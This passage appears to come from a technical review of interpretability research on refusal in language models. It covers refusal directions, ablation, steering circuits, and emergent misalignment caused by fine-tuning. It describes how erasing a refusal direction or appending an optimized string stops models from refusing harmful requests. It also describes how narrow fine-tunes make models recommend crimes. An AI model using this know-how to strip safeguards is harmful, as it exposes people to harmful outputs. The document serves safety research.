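A keyword search flagged the few remaining responses as refusals, but the author read them and found that they were not. Skipping layer 12 made no difference, so the author concluded that refusal is spread redundantly across layers and that no single layer is necessary.

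This doesn't follow, because whatever layer 12 writes stays in the residual stream, where the next ablation can erase it. The difference in means at layer 13 is the difference at layer 12 plus the average difference in what the components in between add:

v₁₃ = v₁₂ + d

If v₁₂ has length 5 and d has length 1 at right angles to it, the cosine between v₁₂ and v₁₃ is 5/√26, or about 0.98. Erasing the direction of v₁₃ then removes 25/26, or 96%, of any signal along v₁₂.

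Suppose only layer 12 wrote the refusal signal, and a head in layer 20 read it. If layer 12 were not ablated, the ablation at layer 13 would still remove nearly all of the signal before it reached that head, and the model would not refuse. The experiment would therefore have given the same result even if refusal had depended entirely on layer 12.

The third condition tests whether the components between two neighboring ablations can cause a refusal by themselves. These components received little of what earlier layers wrote, because the ablation at layer 11 had already erased most of it. To test whether layer 12's output is necessary for refusal, one could replace it with the layer's output on a harmless request, without intervening anywhere else. Even then, later layers could compensate and hide layer 12's importance.

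### Cones of directions

To investigate whether the refusal direction is the only one of its kind, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, 2025) searched for directions by gradient descent instead of computing them from averages. They trained each direction so that adding it made the model refuse harmless requests, and erasing it made the model answer harmful requests without changing its other answers.

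Wollschläger and colleagues then trained sets of orthogonal directions, b₁ to bₙ, and required every mixture with non-negative weights to have the same effects. These mixtures form a concept cone. With two directions, the cone is the quarter of a plane between them. The researchers found cones with up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested, and checked each cone by sampling 256 directions from it. As they added dimensions, more of the sampled directions worked poorly, especially in small models.

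A one-dimensional mechanism can produce a cone, even though a cone seems to imply that refusal needs several dimensions. Suppose later layers add two coordinates, x and y, and the model refuses if the sum is at least 5. Harmful requests give (4, 4) and harmless ones give (0, 0), so the difference in means has a length of about 5.7. Wollschläger and colleagues added vectors as long as the difference in means, and this example does the same.

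| Request and intervention | Activation | x + y | Refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, no intervention | (4, 4) | 8 | yes |
| Harmful, x erased | (0, 4) | 4 | no |
| Harmful, y erased | (4, 0) | 4 | no |
| Harmless, 5.7 added to x | (5.7, 0) | 5.7 | yes |
| Harmless, 5.7 added to y | (0, 5.7) | 5.7 | yes |

Every direction between the two axes passes both tests as well, even though later layers respond only to x + y.

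Larger cones are harder to explain this way. If four orthogonal directions each carried a quarter of the signal, erasing one would leave 75%, and that loss would have to be enough to stop refusals. But in Gemma 2 2B, where the cones worked well up to four dimensions, Siu and colleagues removed over a third of the signal from their direction with almost no effect on behavior.

Wollschläger and colleagues found that orthogonal directions can affect one another, which could account for the discrepancy. They trained a direction orthogonal to the difference in means. Erasing it reduced how far activations in later layers extended along the difference in means, and erasing the difference in means reduced how far they extended along the trained direction. Erasing one direction throughout the network can therefore weaken the signal along others, an effect that can't be seen from the geometry at a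 single layer.

They then looked for directions without this influence. They call two directions representationally independent if erasing either one leaves the other direction's cosine with the activations unchanged at every layer. They found several such refusal directions. Each new one tended to be less effective than the last, but all worked much better than random vectors. In Gemma 2 2B, erasing more of these directions together stopped more refusals, and erasing four or more had a larger effect than erasing the difference in means. Erasing differences in means from several layers was no better than erasing one, as expected if the layers mostly pass along the same signal.

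Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that several independent mechanisms drive refusal. Their evidence supports independent signals, but these signals may still feed a single mechanism. In the example above, x and y do not influence each other, but whether the model refuses depends only on their sum. If some harmful requests gave (6, 6) instead of (4, 4), erasing x alone would leave a sum of 6 and the model would still refuse them, while erasing both coordinates would stop the refusals. So a larger effect from erasing more directions does not show that each direction acts through a separate mechanism.

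Trained directions may also work through routes the model does not normally use. Wollschläger and colleagues showed that adding text to the prompt can reduce the activation along one of their independent directions, so real inputs can at least affect it. But they optimized the text to do this, so the result is little evidence of how the model uses the direction on ordinary requests.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

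Models also decline requests that are not harmful. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a separate difference in means for each of eleven kinds of refusal in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. These kinds included refusals of requests with missing information, requests for things the model cannot do, such as drawing, and questions that treat the model as a person.

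The directions ranged from similar to unrelated. The directions for hate speech and help with crimes had a cosine of 0.92, while the general safety direction and the one for incomplete requests had a cosine of 0.13. Sampling error cannot explain the low values, since directions computed from new samples of the same category had cosines of at least 0.95 on average. Ten of the eleven contrasts also used the same pool of harmless requests, which should have made the directions more alike.

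But the directions had similar effects when Joad and colleagues steered with them. At the highest strength in Gemma, every direction made the model refuse at least 98% of harmful requests and 88% of harmless ones. This is weak evidence of similarity, because any effective vector might do the same if it were strong enough. The results at intermediate strengths are more convincing. At a strength of 30, the direction for crimes made the model refuse 98% of harmful requests and 66% of harmless ones. The direction for questions that treat the model as a person needed a strength of 60 to produce similar rates, 100% and 66%. The directions therefore required different strengths but produced a similar balance of justified and needless refusals.

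The directions did affect how the model refused. Steering along the direction for incomplete requests produced replies that asked for more context, while the direction for treating the model as a person produced reminders that it was an AI without feelings. One explanation is that each direction combines a shared component that promotes refusal with a component specific to its category. Joad and colleagues found some support for this using sparse autoencoders. Of the 1,000 features most associated with each kind of refusal at layer 20 of Gemma, 517 were common to all eleven kinds. The shared pool of harmless requests may have contributed to this overlap.

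Ablation separated the categories more clearly. Joad and colleagues chose harmful requests so that the models normally refused half of them. In Gemma, erasing any one of the seven safety-related directions lowered the refusal rate to 0–15%. Erasing any one of the other four lowered it only to 34–45%, so refusals of harmful requests depended much less on those directions.

In Llama, none of the eleven ablations clearly worked. The refusal rate started at 50% by design, though another of Joad and colleagues' tables gives 44%, and ended between 35% and 64%, depending on the direction. They suggest that redundant paths to refusal survived the ablation. But Wang and colleagues suppressed refusals of harmful requests in the same model by erasing one direction in the middle third of the layers, and the layer-skipping experiment suppressed nearly all such refusals.

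The depth of the intervention may explain this. Joad and colleagues took their Llama directions from layers 15 and 16, but they do not specify the layers at which they erased them. Reblitz-Richardson patched activations between matched requests in the same model. At layer 16, patching in harmful content shifted the model toward refusal, but patching it out had no clear effect. In earlier layers, patching it out had a consistent effect. Refusal in Llama seems to be determined before layer 16, so erasing the direction only at that depth would come too late, while steering there could still cause new refusals. This would produce the pattern that Joad and colleagues found, but nobody has tested it by varying the layers in their setup.

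### A direction for refusal or for harm?

The usual contrast is between harmful requests, which the model refuses, and harmless ones, which it answers. The difference in means may therefore represent the refusal, the harmfulness of the request, or both.

Joad and colleagues separated refusal from the harmfulness of the request in Gemma. They computed one direction from harmless requests only, by comparing those the model needlessly refused with those it answered, and another from harmful requests only, by the same comparison. The usual refusal direction had a cosine similarity of about 0.10 with the first and 0.47 with the second. Both values should have been high if the usual direction represented refusal alone. The estimate from harmless requests was somewhat noisier than the others, but not by enough to explain such a low cosine.

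The steered responses also suggest that the direction represents harm. When Arditi and colleagues added the refusal vector to Gemma 7B, the model refused to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. In the 2023 experiments, patching the refusal heads led Llama 2 to output a warning that a fishing rod might be used without a license. A vector that only triggered refusal could have produced an apology without a safety reason, but a model may also generate such a reason for any refusal it has started to write.

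If r mainly represents harm, refusals of harmful requests would depend on it because they depend on recognizing harm. Later layers would turn that signal into a refusal, and other behaviors might use it too. Reblitz-Richardson found evidence of such shared use in Llama 3.1 8B, where erasing the refusal direction lowered accuracy on moral judgments from 75% to 60%, while erasing random directions left it at about 75%. But in OLMo-3, erasing the refusal direction hardly affected moral judgments, so the direction may not have the same role in every model.

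### Refusing because of an instruction

A model can also refuse because an instruction tells it to decline everything. Wang and colleagues could not reliably control this kind of refusal even with five directions. For refusals of harmful requests, by contrast, using more than one direction brought little improvement.

They tested ablation on 50 requests in each of four settings: harmful requests alone, harmful requests with an instruction to refuse anything harmful, harmful requests with an instruction to refuse everything, and harmless requests with an instruction to refuse everything. Ablating the safety direction suppressed refusals in the first two settings but had little effect in the two where the model was told to refuse everything.

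An earlier result from Arditi and colleagues also suggested this. After they removed the refusal direction from three Llama 2 models, the models gave harmful responses to 61–80% of test requests when there was no system prompt. With Llama 2's standard system prompt, which tells the model to avoid harmful content, the rate was 4–23%. The researchers suspected that the models had lost their usual mechanism for refusing but could still follow an instruction not to cause harm. The system prompt made little difference for the Qwen models, whose prompt has no such instruction.

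To build directions for refusal in general, Wang and colleagues instead paired each harmless request with a response that refused it and a response that complied, then compared the activations at the last token. In Llama, erasing up to five of the resulting directions did not suppress refusals in any setting. In Qwen, erasing them reduced refusals, but erasing three or more also made the responses less coherent.

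The failure may partly result from taking these directions from the last token of the response. By then the model has read the whole response, so the activations may represent the text of a refusal more than the decision to refuse. Directions taken from the end of the instruction, before any response, might work better. "Not captured by five dimensions" therefore applies only to dimensions found this way. Possibly no small set of directions would work, because refusing on instruction may rely on the same general ability as following any other instruction.

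### In which senses refusal is localized

Refusal of harmful requests is localized in a few dimensions. In most of the models tested, a single direction can both cause and prevent it, though that direction may represent harm, and other directions may also work. The claim does not extend to refusal in general.

Siu and colleagues describe a different kind of concentration, in the activation's coordinates. About 51–54% of the coordinates held 95% of the squared length of the refusal direction r, and erasing r along those coordinates alone worked nearly as well as erasing it completely. They take this as a sign that r is partly aligned with the coordinate axes. But a random direction is about as concentrated, with 95% of its squared length in about 55% of the coordinates. As a control, they rotated r randomly, and the intervention then had almost no effect. This doesn't support their interpretation,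 because a randomly rotated r is just a random direction, and erasing one should not stop refusals anyway.

Many components contribute to the refusal signal. Siu and colleagues selected 10 to 13 of 27 to 39 components, and the rest still wrote a substantial part of the signal. Attention layers made the largest single contributions, but no small group of heads has turned out to be necessary.

Adding or erasing r changes what every later component receives, so neither intervention shows whether only a few of those components use r to produce refusal. Tracing the effect of a refusal vector through later layers gives better evidence. Cheng and colleagues did this and found a circuit containing about a tenth of the connections.

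Erasing r by editing the model's weights means changing many of them. Arditi and colleagues point out that erasing r at every layer is equivalent to changing every matrix that writes to the residual stream so that none can write along r. In a 32-layer model, this changes nearly every number in about 65 matrices. Siu and colleagues' results suggest that changing 10 to 13 matrices would have most of the effect, but these still contain over a hundred million numbers.

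Dividing the weights into larger pieces changes the count. The change to each matrix removes one simple piece, the part of its output along r, so refusal might depend on about a dozen such pieces. In Phi-4-mini, removing about that many reduced general ability only slightly, whereas removing the corresponding piece from every earlier component reduced it a great deal.

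## Which components carry the effect of a steering vector

To find the components that turn an added vector into a refusal, Cheng and colleagues patched between steered and unsteered runs. They looked for a small set of connections that could account for the difference between the two runs.

### Tracing a vector through later layers

The two runs share a prompt, and their activations are the same up to the steering layer. From there on, a connection leads from each component's output to the input of each later component. Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can change one component's contribution to one later input without changing what any other component receives. The procedure has four steps:

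1. Generate a response with steering, then feed that text to the model both with and without the vector. If each run wrote its own response, the texts would soon diverge, and comparing them word by word would mean little.
2. At each position, find the next token that each run prefers. Let m be the logit of the steered run's choice minus the logit of the unsteered run's choice. Skip positions where the two choices agree.
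3. Estimate how much m would rise if a single connection carried its steered signal while everything else stayed unsteered.
4. Rank the connections by this estimate and keep the highest-ranked ones that lie on a path from the steering layer to the logits. Add more until the set reproduces enough of the effect.

Testing every connection separately would take nearly 200,000 runs per prompt in the largest model, so Cheng and colleagues approximated step 3:

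score(u → v) = (u_steered − u_unsteered) · g

Here u is the earlier component's output, and g is the gradient of m with respect to the later component's input. This gradient was averaged over ten steering strengths between zero and the full strength. A component that responds only above a threshold has zero gradient at low strengths, so measuring the gradient only there would miss it.

Faithfulness is the share of the full effect that a circuit C reproduces by itself:

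F(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

In this formula, m(M) is the score with ordinary steering, m(∅) is the score without steering, and m(C) is the score when only the connections in C carry steered signals. Suppose the unsteered model prefers "Sure" to "Sorry" by 4 logits, so m(∅) = −4, and the steered model prefers "Sorry" by 6. If steering through C alone makes the model prefer "Sorry" by 4.5, the faithfulness of C is (4.5 + 4)/(6 + 4) = 0.85. Faithfulness is not the share of responses that a circuit changes, since a circuit with m(C) = 1 would have a faithfulness of only 0.5 even though the model would already choose "Sorry".

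### Different vectors, nearly the same circuit

Cheng and colleagues counted a circuit as faithful if it recovered at least 85% of the steering effect. For difference-in-means vectors, a circuit with about a tenth of the connections was enough.

| Model | Steering layer | Possible connections | Connections in the circuit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 15 | 8,790 | 900 | 10% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12 | 124,441 | 13,500 | 11% |
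| Qwen 3 8B | 20 | 195,865 | 16,100 | 8% |

Steering through the connections outside the circuit had near-zero faithfulness, although they made up about nine tenths of all connections.

In Gemma and Llama, they then trained two other refusal vectors at the same layers, one to make desired responses more likely and the other to make them more likely than the opposite responses. The cosines between the three kinds of vector were only 0.10 to 0.42, yet about 90% of the connections in the smaller of any two circuits were also in the larger one. By chance, a circuit with 14% of all connections would contain only about 14% of another circuit's connections.

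A circuit found with one steering vector also recovered most of the effect of another, while random circuits twice the size recovered less than 10%. One would expect this if later layers respond to only part of each vector, as in the null-space argument.

The three vectors were not fully independent, though. Cheng and colleagues generated the training examples of compliance with harmful requests by steering the models with the difference in means, so the trained vectors were partly optimized to reproduce its effects. The study also did not compare these vectors with one for an unrelated behavior. Any change in a response has to pass through components that produce fluent text, so two circuits could share many of those components without sharing any specific to refusal, and comparing them with random circuits does not control for this.

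### Where a head looks and what it copies

Leaving out rescaling, an attention head at position i adds up what it copies from each position j:

output at i = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ(hⱼW)

The weights Aᵢⱼ add up to 1 and determine which tokens the head attends to, and the matrix W determines what it copies from them. A steering vector could make the head attend to a different token or change what it copies from the same token.

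To separate these effects, Cheng and colleagues ran each model without steering for every new token, saved all the attention weights, and forced the steered run to use them. In other experiments, they froze what the heads copied or blocked some of the vector's direct effects. The table shows the average loss of steering success across the three models, combining tests of causing and preventing refusals.

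| Change to the steered run | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Freeze where heads look | 8.83 |
| Freeze what heads copy | 64 |
| Stop heads from copying the added vector directly | 47 |
| Hide the added vector from the MLPs' inputs | 45.17 |

The losses add up to more than 100% because the interventions overlap. Freezing the attention patterns weakened the steering effect most in Llama, where the share of harmful requests the model answered fell from 85% to 70%.

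Part of the reason is that steering adds the same vector v at every token. Each hⱼ becomes hⱼ + v, so the head's output gains

Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ(vW) = vW

wherever the head looks. For example, suppose a harmful word has an extent of 4 along the refusal direction and the other words have none. A head that gives the harmful word 90% of its attention picks up 3.6, while one that gives it 10% picks up only 0.4. If steering adds 4 at every word instead, both heads pick up 4. Adding the vector at a single token might therefore make attention weights matter much more. The directions that Tanyel and Ayvaz trained did depend heavily on changes in attention, but they patched those at one token.

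Where heads attend matters in ordinary refusals. The eight heads that Arditi and colleagues found to write most strongly along the refusal direction normally attend to the request. When the researchers appended a string optimized to prevent refusal, the heads attended to that string instead and wrote much less along the direction. But these heads produce the refusal signal, whereas Cheng and colleagues studied what happens once the signal is present.

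The product vW also gives a clue to what a head contributes. Cheng and colleagues applied the logit lens to it and found words such as "prohibition" and "forbidding" for one head in Gemma, with all three kinds of vector. Applying the logit lens directly to one of the trained vectors showed nothing intelligible. However, the researchers chose the highlighted words by hand from each head's top 20, and many of the other words have no obvious connection to refusal.

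### Is a tenth of the connections compact?

A tenth is small compared with the whole network, and random circuits of twice that size fail. But the figure depends heavily on what counts as a connection. Cheng and colleagues gave each head separate inputs for where it looks and for what it copies. Most of the possible connections lead to the inputs that control where heads look, which steering hardly uses. Their counts for Gemma imply the following breakdown:

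| Connections leading to | Possible | In the circuit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where heads look | 6,072 | about 87 | 1% |
| What heads copy | 2,024 | about 329 | 16% |
| MLPs | 594 | about 392 | 66% |
| Logits | 100 | about 92 | 92% |

The circuit contains about 30% of the connections outside the top row. The corresponding figures are 27% for Llama and 25% for Qwen.

The last row matters most for localization. In Gemma, the 100 possible connections to the logits come from the steering layer and from the 88 attention heads and 11 MLPs from that layer onward. About 92 of these connections are in the circuit, and only one can come from the steering layer itself, so at least 91 of the 99 heads and MLPs take part. The circuit leaves out most connections but hardly any components, so it is not localized in the "few readers" sense. The count ignores the size of each connection's effect, so some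 of these components may contribute very little.

This also makes the complement's failure less impressive. Only about eight connections to the logits remained outside Gemma's 900-connection circuit, so the complement had little chance of affecting the output. But Cheng and colleagues found near-zero faithfulness for the complements at every circuit size they tested, including smaller circuits, whose complements contain more of those connections.

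The vector can be much sparser than the circuit. Cheng and colleagues kept only 9 of the 3,072 coordinates of Llama's difference-in-means vector. On one test, this sparse vector still made the model answer 83% of harmful requests, compared with 87% for the full vector. But it made the model refuse only 4.5% of harmless requests, compared with 97% for the full vector. With about 120 coordinates, the vector still worked well for both suppressing and causing refusals. Testing suppression alone would have greatly underestimated how much of the vector is needed to cause refusals.

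### Steered refusals and ordinary refusals

The circuit that carries a steered refusal might differ from the one behind an ordinary refusal. Cheng and colleagues traced only the layers from the steering site onward, so their circuits leave out the components that detect a harmful request and write the refusal signal. Even in later layers, ordinary refusals could use routes that do not depend on the added vector. Shih, Winnicki and Darve found a similar difference in their editing experiments, where cutting one connection removed nearly all of an edit's effect but left most unedited answers correct.

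Steering and prompting also produce different activations. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove that, with probability 1, no prompt produces exactly the same activations as a steered run. Prompts can produce only a countable set of points in a continuous space, and adding a vector almost never yields one of them. However, a steered activation could differ from a natural one by only a billionth, and later layers would then produce practically the same output from both. The proof therefore does not show that steered and ordinary refusals use different circuits.

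*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) proposes that successive layers pull disturbed activations back toward natural ones, and that steering works by moving an activation into a different natural region. If so, a steered run could start with unnatural activations and then converge on the route the model ordinarily takes to the same behavior.

To test whether steering and ordinary refusal share a circuit, a researcher could trace the difference between a harmful prompt and a closely matched harmless one over the same layers as the steering vector. If they do, the two circuits should overlap more with each other than with the circuit of an unrelated vector. Each should also recover the other's effect, as the circuits for the three refusal vectors did. Cutting the steering circuit should stop ordinary refusals on harmful prompts without making the model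 incoherent.

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, come closest to this comparison. Subtracting a refusal vector at layer 15 of Qwen2.5-7B reduced refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 3%. A circuit with 4.1% of the later connections carried most of this effect. When the vector could act only through that circuit, the model refused 9% of requests, and when they cut the circuit, steering had no effect. These figures come from text the model wrote freely, so they are more direct evidence for the circuit's role than faithfulness on a fixed response is.

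They also looked for the connections that produce the refusal signal at layer 15 by comparing normal runs with runs in which they had erased the refusal direction at every layer. Resetting 3,000 of the earlier connections to their values in the erased runs stopped most refusals. Restoring only the activation's projection onto the refusal direction at layer 15 then recovered 94% of the lost preference for refusing. This fits the view that the direction normally carries refusal. But they had chosen those connections for their effect on this projection, so resetting them was likely to reduce refusal mainly by changing it.

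Both refusal experiments produced the contrast by intervening on the direction, not by changing the prompt. Their main results also include no test of whether the steering circuit carries ordinary refusals, so this remains plausible but untested.

For sycophancy, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu studied a natural contrast between instructions to be sycophantic and instructions not to be. Steering at layer 20 lowered the average sycophancy score from 80 to 39, and about 3,000 connections carried almost the whole effect. Tracing the instructions' effect from input to output gave a much larger circuit. Nearly 10,000 connections had a faithfulness of only 17%, and nearly 100,000 reached 77%. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu acknowledge that these counts are not directly comparable, because the larger circuit spans the whole network and the smaller one begins at layer 20.

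A second experiment avoids that problem by intervening at one layer. They took runs with the sycophantic instruction and replaced parts of the layer 20 activations with those from runs with the opposite instruction. They then measured how much of the instruction's effect on the model's preference between stored answers disappeared:

| Part replaced at layer 20 | Share of the instruction's effect removed |
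|---|---|
| Extent along the steering direction | 30% |
| Everything except that extent | 49% |
| Whole activation | 81% |

The steering direction therefore carries a substantial part of the natural effect, but a larger part lies outside it. A compact steering circuit would leave out much of what the model does when an instruction makes it sycophantic.

A behavior may also have more than one natural circuit, so a steering circuit could match one and not another. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied questions that models answered correctly until the user endorsed a wrong answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, a few early attention heads carried the user's opinion to the last token, where it influenced later heads that retrieve the answer. Ablating a small set of the early heads removed most of the sycophancy with little loss of accuracy.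 When the user only asked "Are you sure?", different heads suppressed the original answer.

### Choosing where to steer from unsteered runs

Generative causal mediation reverses the order by locating components before steering. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, start with contrasting prompts and long responses, such as one response in prose and one in verse. They measure how much each attention head in an unsteered model contributes to the difference between the responses, then steer the heads with the largest effects. If the components that produce ordinary behavior are also good places to steer, this should work better than choosing heads in other ways.

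One study compared three causal methods of choosing attention heads with two baselines. The causal methods were activation patching, a faster gradient-based approximation of it, and knocking out one head at a time. One baseline was to choose the heads whose outputs best allowed a linear classifier to detect the concept, and the other was to choose heads at random. The tasks were to cause refusal, reduce sycophancy and switch to verse in three models with 10 to 14 billion parameters. A response counted as a success only if another model gave it top scores for the concept, relevance and fluency.

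| Method of choosing heads | Average success, all tests | Verse in SOLAR-10.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | 40% | 46% |
| Gradient approximation | 40% | 46% |
| Linear classifiers | 34% | 15% |
| Random choice | 27% | 13% |
| Knockouts | 26% | 21% |

The averages include many steering strengths and numbers of heads, while the verse column covers only difference-in-means steering. Patching beat both baselines overall, but knockouts did slightly worse than random choice. Redundancy could explain the knockout result, since removing one head may have little effect if another can do the same job, just as an OR gate stays on when only one of its two active inputs is turned off.

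The advantage also depended on how they made the steering vectors. With differences in means, at least one causal measure significantly outperformed a given baseline in 94% of comparisons. With trained interventions, that fell to 44%, in line with Wang and Veitch's finding that training can make randomly chosen heads work as well as carefully selected ones. (Counting the best of three measures also favors the causal methods.)

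For some behaviors, the choice of heads hardly mattered. Steering a random 3% of heads eliminated sycophancy on one set of prompts, and in some models and tasks, steering every head worked as well as steering a selected few. Causal selection is useful for finding a small set of heads to steer, and its success suggests some overlap between steering and ordinary behavior. But it only compares places to add a vector, so steering and ordinary behavior could still take different routes from those heads to the output.

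## Misalignment learned in fine-tuning, and the direction different models share

Models learn to refuse and to flatter during training that outside researchers can rarely observe. Emergent misalignment is easier to study because researchers can create it themselves and compare the model with its earlier, well-behaved version.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers that contained security flaws and did not mention them. The model then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. The effect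 largely disappeared when the training prompts presented the same code as material for a security course.

Most later experiments fine-tune models on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. A judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer usually counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. Rates are hard to compare across experiments because the questions and the judges differ. Nadaf cites a replication attempt by Schreiber and Goldstein that found the effect consistently in only 2 of 12 open-weight models.

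### Erasing and adding the direction

In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) studied several fine-tuned versions of one Qwen2.5 model. They computed a direction as the difference in mean activations between misaligned and aligned behavior. In Nadaf's summary of the results, erasing the direction computed at layer 24 from every layer reduced one model's misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%, and erasing it from layer 24 alone reduced them to 4%. Erasing the same direction removed 90% and 78% of the misalignment in two other models, which had different training data and adapters. Directions computed separately from different models had cosine similarities above 0.8 at all but four layers.

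Adding such a direction has given less consistent results. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, took a direction from one Qwen2.5-32B model and added it to another that shared only its pretraining. The second model then gave misaligned answers 2.8% of the time, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. Nadaf had much more success with a subspace of a few dimensions in Qwen2.5-14B. Nadaf found it without using a misaligned model, by comparing the model's activations on the same text after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and after one that described the same speaker as careful. Adding this subspace to the original model at increasing strengths produced misaligned answers 0, 0.3, 5.6, 19.8 and 45.4% of the time. A fine-tuned model gave them 27.7% of the time on the same questions, and adding a random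 vector had no effect.

*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) added differences between the activations of fine-tuned and original models, and usually found the strongest effect in the middle-to-late layers.

Shifting the activations was enough to misalign Nadaf's original model, so that model's weights must already have contained whatever turns the shift into coherent misaligned answers. Fine-tuning may therefore need to supply little more than the shift.

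### What a rank-one adapter installs

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the resources needed for fine-tuning by keeping the original weights fixed and training a small addition to them, called an adapter. The simplest adapter has rank one. It changes a weight matrix in the same way as a ROME edit, so it acts like a steering vector whose strength depends on the input. It consists of two trained vectors. For a 5,120 by 5,120 matrix, these contain 10,240 numbers in total, compared with about 26 million in the matrix.

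*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) found that one rank-one adapter can make a model broadly misaligned. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced this in Qwen2.5-14B with risky financial advice. They also produced misalignment with rank-32 adapters throughout the network. (Some of their other results were fragile. Models that they had realigned with good advice seemed to resist becoming misaligned again, but this resistance disappeared once the good answers were no longer than the bad ones.)

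A small adapter can be enough to install a disposition without containing the mechanism that produces the behavior. Suppose a model gives misaligned answers whenever r·h is at least 3, and an existing MLP in layer 30 writes 2 along r for every unit that its input extends along another direction, e. Three different changes would then misalign the model:

| Change | Written along e | Resulting r·h |
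|---|---|---|
| One adapter in layer 24 writes 2 along e | 2 | 4 |
| One adapter in layer 32 writes 3 along r | 0 | 3 |
| Thirty adapters each write 0.1 along r | 0 | 3 |

Deleting the adapter from either single-adapter model would remove the misalignment, but fine-tuning could have put the disposition in another layer or spread it over more weights. In all three cases, the same original weights turn a high value of r·h into misaligned answers, even though the layer 24 adapter doesn't write along r.

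Something similar seems to happen in real models. Nadaf notes that in the experiments by Soligo and colleagues, a rank-one adapter's output vector had a cosine similarity of only 0.04 with the misalignment direction. Removing the misalignment direction from the adapter's output reduced misaligned answers only from 17% to 13%, although erasing that direction from the residual stream could remove nearly all of them. Later layers must therefore have turned much of the adapter's output into a signal along the misalignment direction.

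Nadaf also tried to prevent misalignment by stopping the weights from learning to write in the reckless-speaker subspace. For each matrix that writes to the residual stream, the method removed the part of the weight update that would write in that subspace. The fine-tuned model still gave misaligned answers 26.6% of the time, compared with 26.7% without the restriction. In the toy network, preventing new weights from writing along r would fail in the same way, because training could still produce the adapter that writes along e.

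After training, subtracting the part of the weight change that lay in the subspace did not reduce misalignment either. That part was only 0.3% of the total weight change in the fine-tuned models. Nadaf also removed the subspace from the output of matrices that write to the residual stream. The edited model became misaligned at the same steering strength as before, and about 97% of a newly extracted subspace lay inside the removed one.

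### Other ranks and full fine-tuning

Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code, both with adapters of several ranks and by changing all its weights. They compared the average change in activations with a misalignment direction.

| Training | Misaligned answers | Cosine with the direction |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 1 | 10.4% | 0.17 |
| Rank 32 | 5.1% | 0.11 |
| Rank 64 | 1.3% | 0.05 |
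| All weights | 0.3% | −0.10 |

Both the behavior and the change along the direction varied across ranks. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a small adapter cannot easily learn the narrow task of writing insecure code, so training instead strengthens a disposition the model already has. With more trainable weights, the model can learn the narrow task directly.

The cosines are weaker evidence for this than they look. Drake and Eberstadt estimated the direction from misaligned models with rank-32 adapters, which favors a positive cosine for models trained that way. Full fine-tuning on *secure* code also moved activations slightly against the direction, so the negative sign is not specific to insecure code. In the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of the model, misalignment was about 2% or less at every rank.

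Training on bad medical advice gave a different result. Full fine-tuning on it made the 32-billion-parameter model give misaligned answers about 22% of the time. When Drake and Eberstadt kept only the R largest rank-one pieces of the weight change, misalignment rose steadily with R until it approached the full rate, so this training run had spread the disposition over many pieces. The number of weights that carry a learned disposition can therefore depend on how the model learned it.

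These experiments vary the adapter's rank but not its location. One could test the effect of location by training the same rank-one adapter at each layer in turn and comparing the directions that appear in later layers. If the directions agreed, they would probably depend more on the original network than on where the adapter was added.

### The same attention heads in three models

Separately fine-tuned models may also share some of the attention heads that produce the misalignment signal. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B separately on medical, financial and sports advice, with rank-32 adapters on its attention and MLP matrices. They copied one head's output at a time from each fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far this moved the layer 23 activation toward the misalignment direction. Of the 368 heads,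 the same three ranked among the five with the largest effect in all three models.

They then ran the fine-tuned models with the outputs of each one's top five heads replaced by those of the original model:

| Training data | No replacement | Top five heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

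The numbers are rates of misaligned answers to nine questions, with 16 answers per question. Five heads evidently account for much of the effect, but misalignment remained in all three models, especially the medical one.

This locates part of the path the signal takes, but not the weights that store the disposition. A head's output can change because fine-tuning changed its weights or because it now receives different inputs from earlier layers, and the replacement undoes both changes. To separate the two causes, one could restore only the five heads' original weights and leave their inputs as they are in the fine-tuned model.

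### Where the shared direction stops being shared

The medical, financial and sports advice datasets cover different topics, but all three consist of people asking what to do and getting bad answers. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, compared directions from more varied training data, including a dataset of odd aesthetic preferences, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. They also rewrote some datasets as code while keeping the content, for example by making the preference for recorder solos the return value of a function.

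| Model | Training data compared | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
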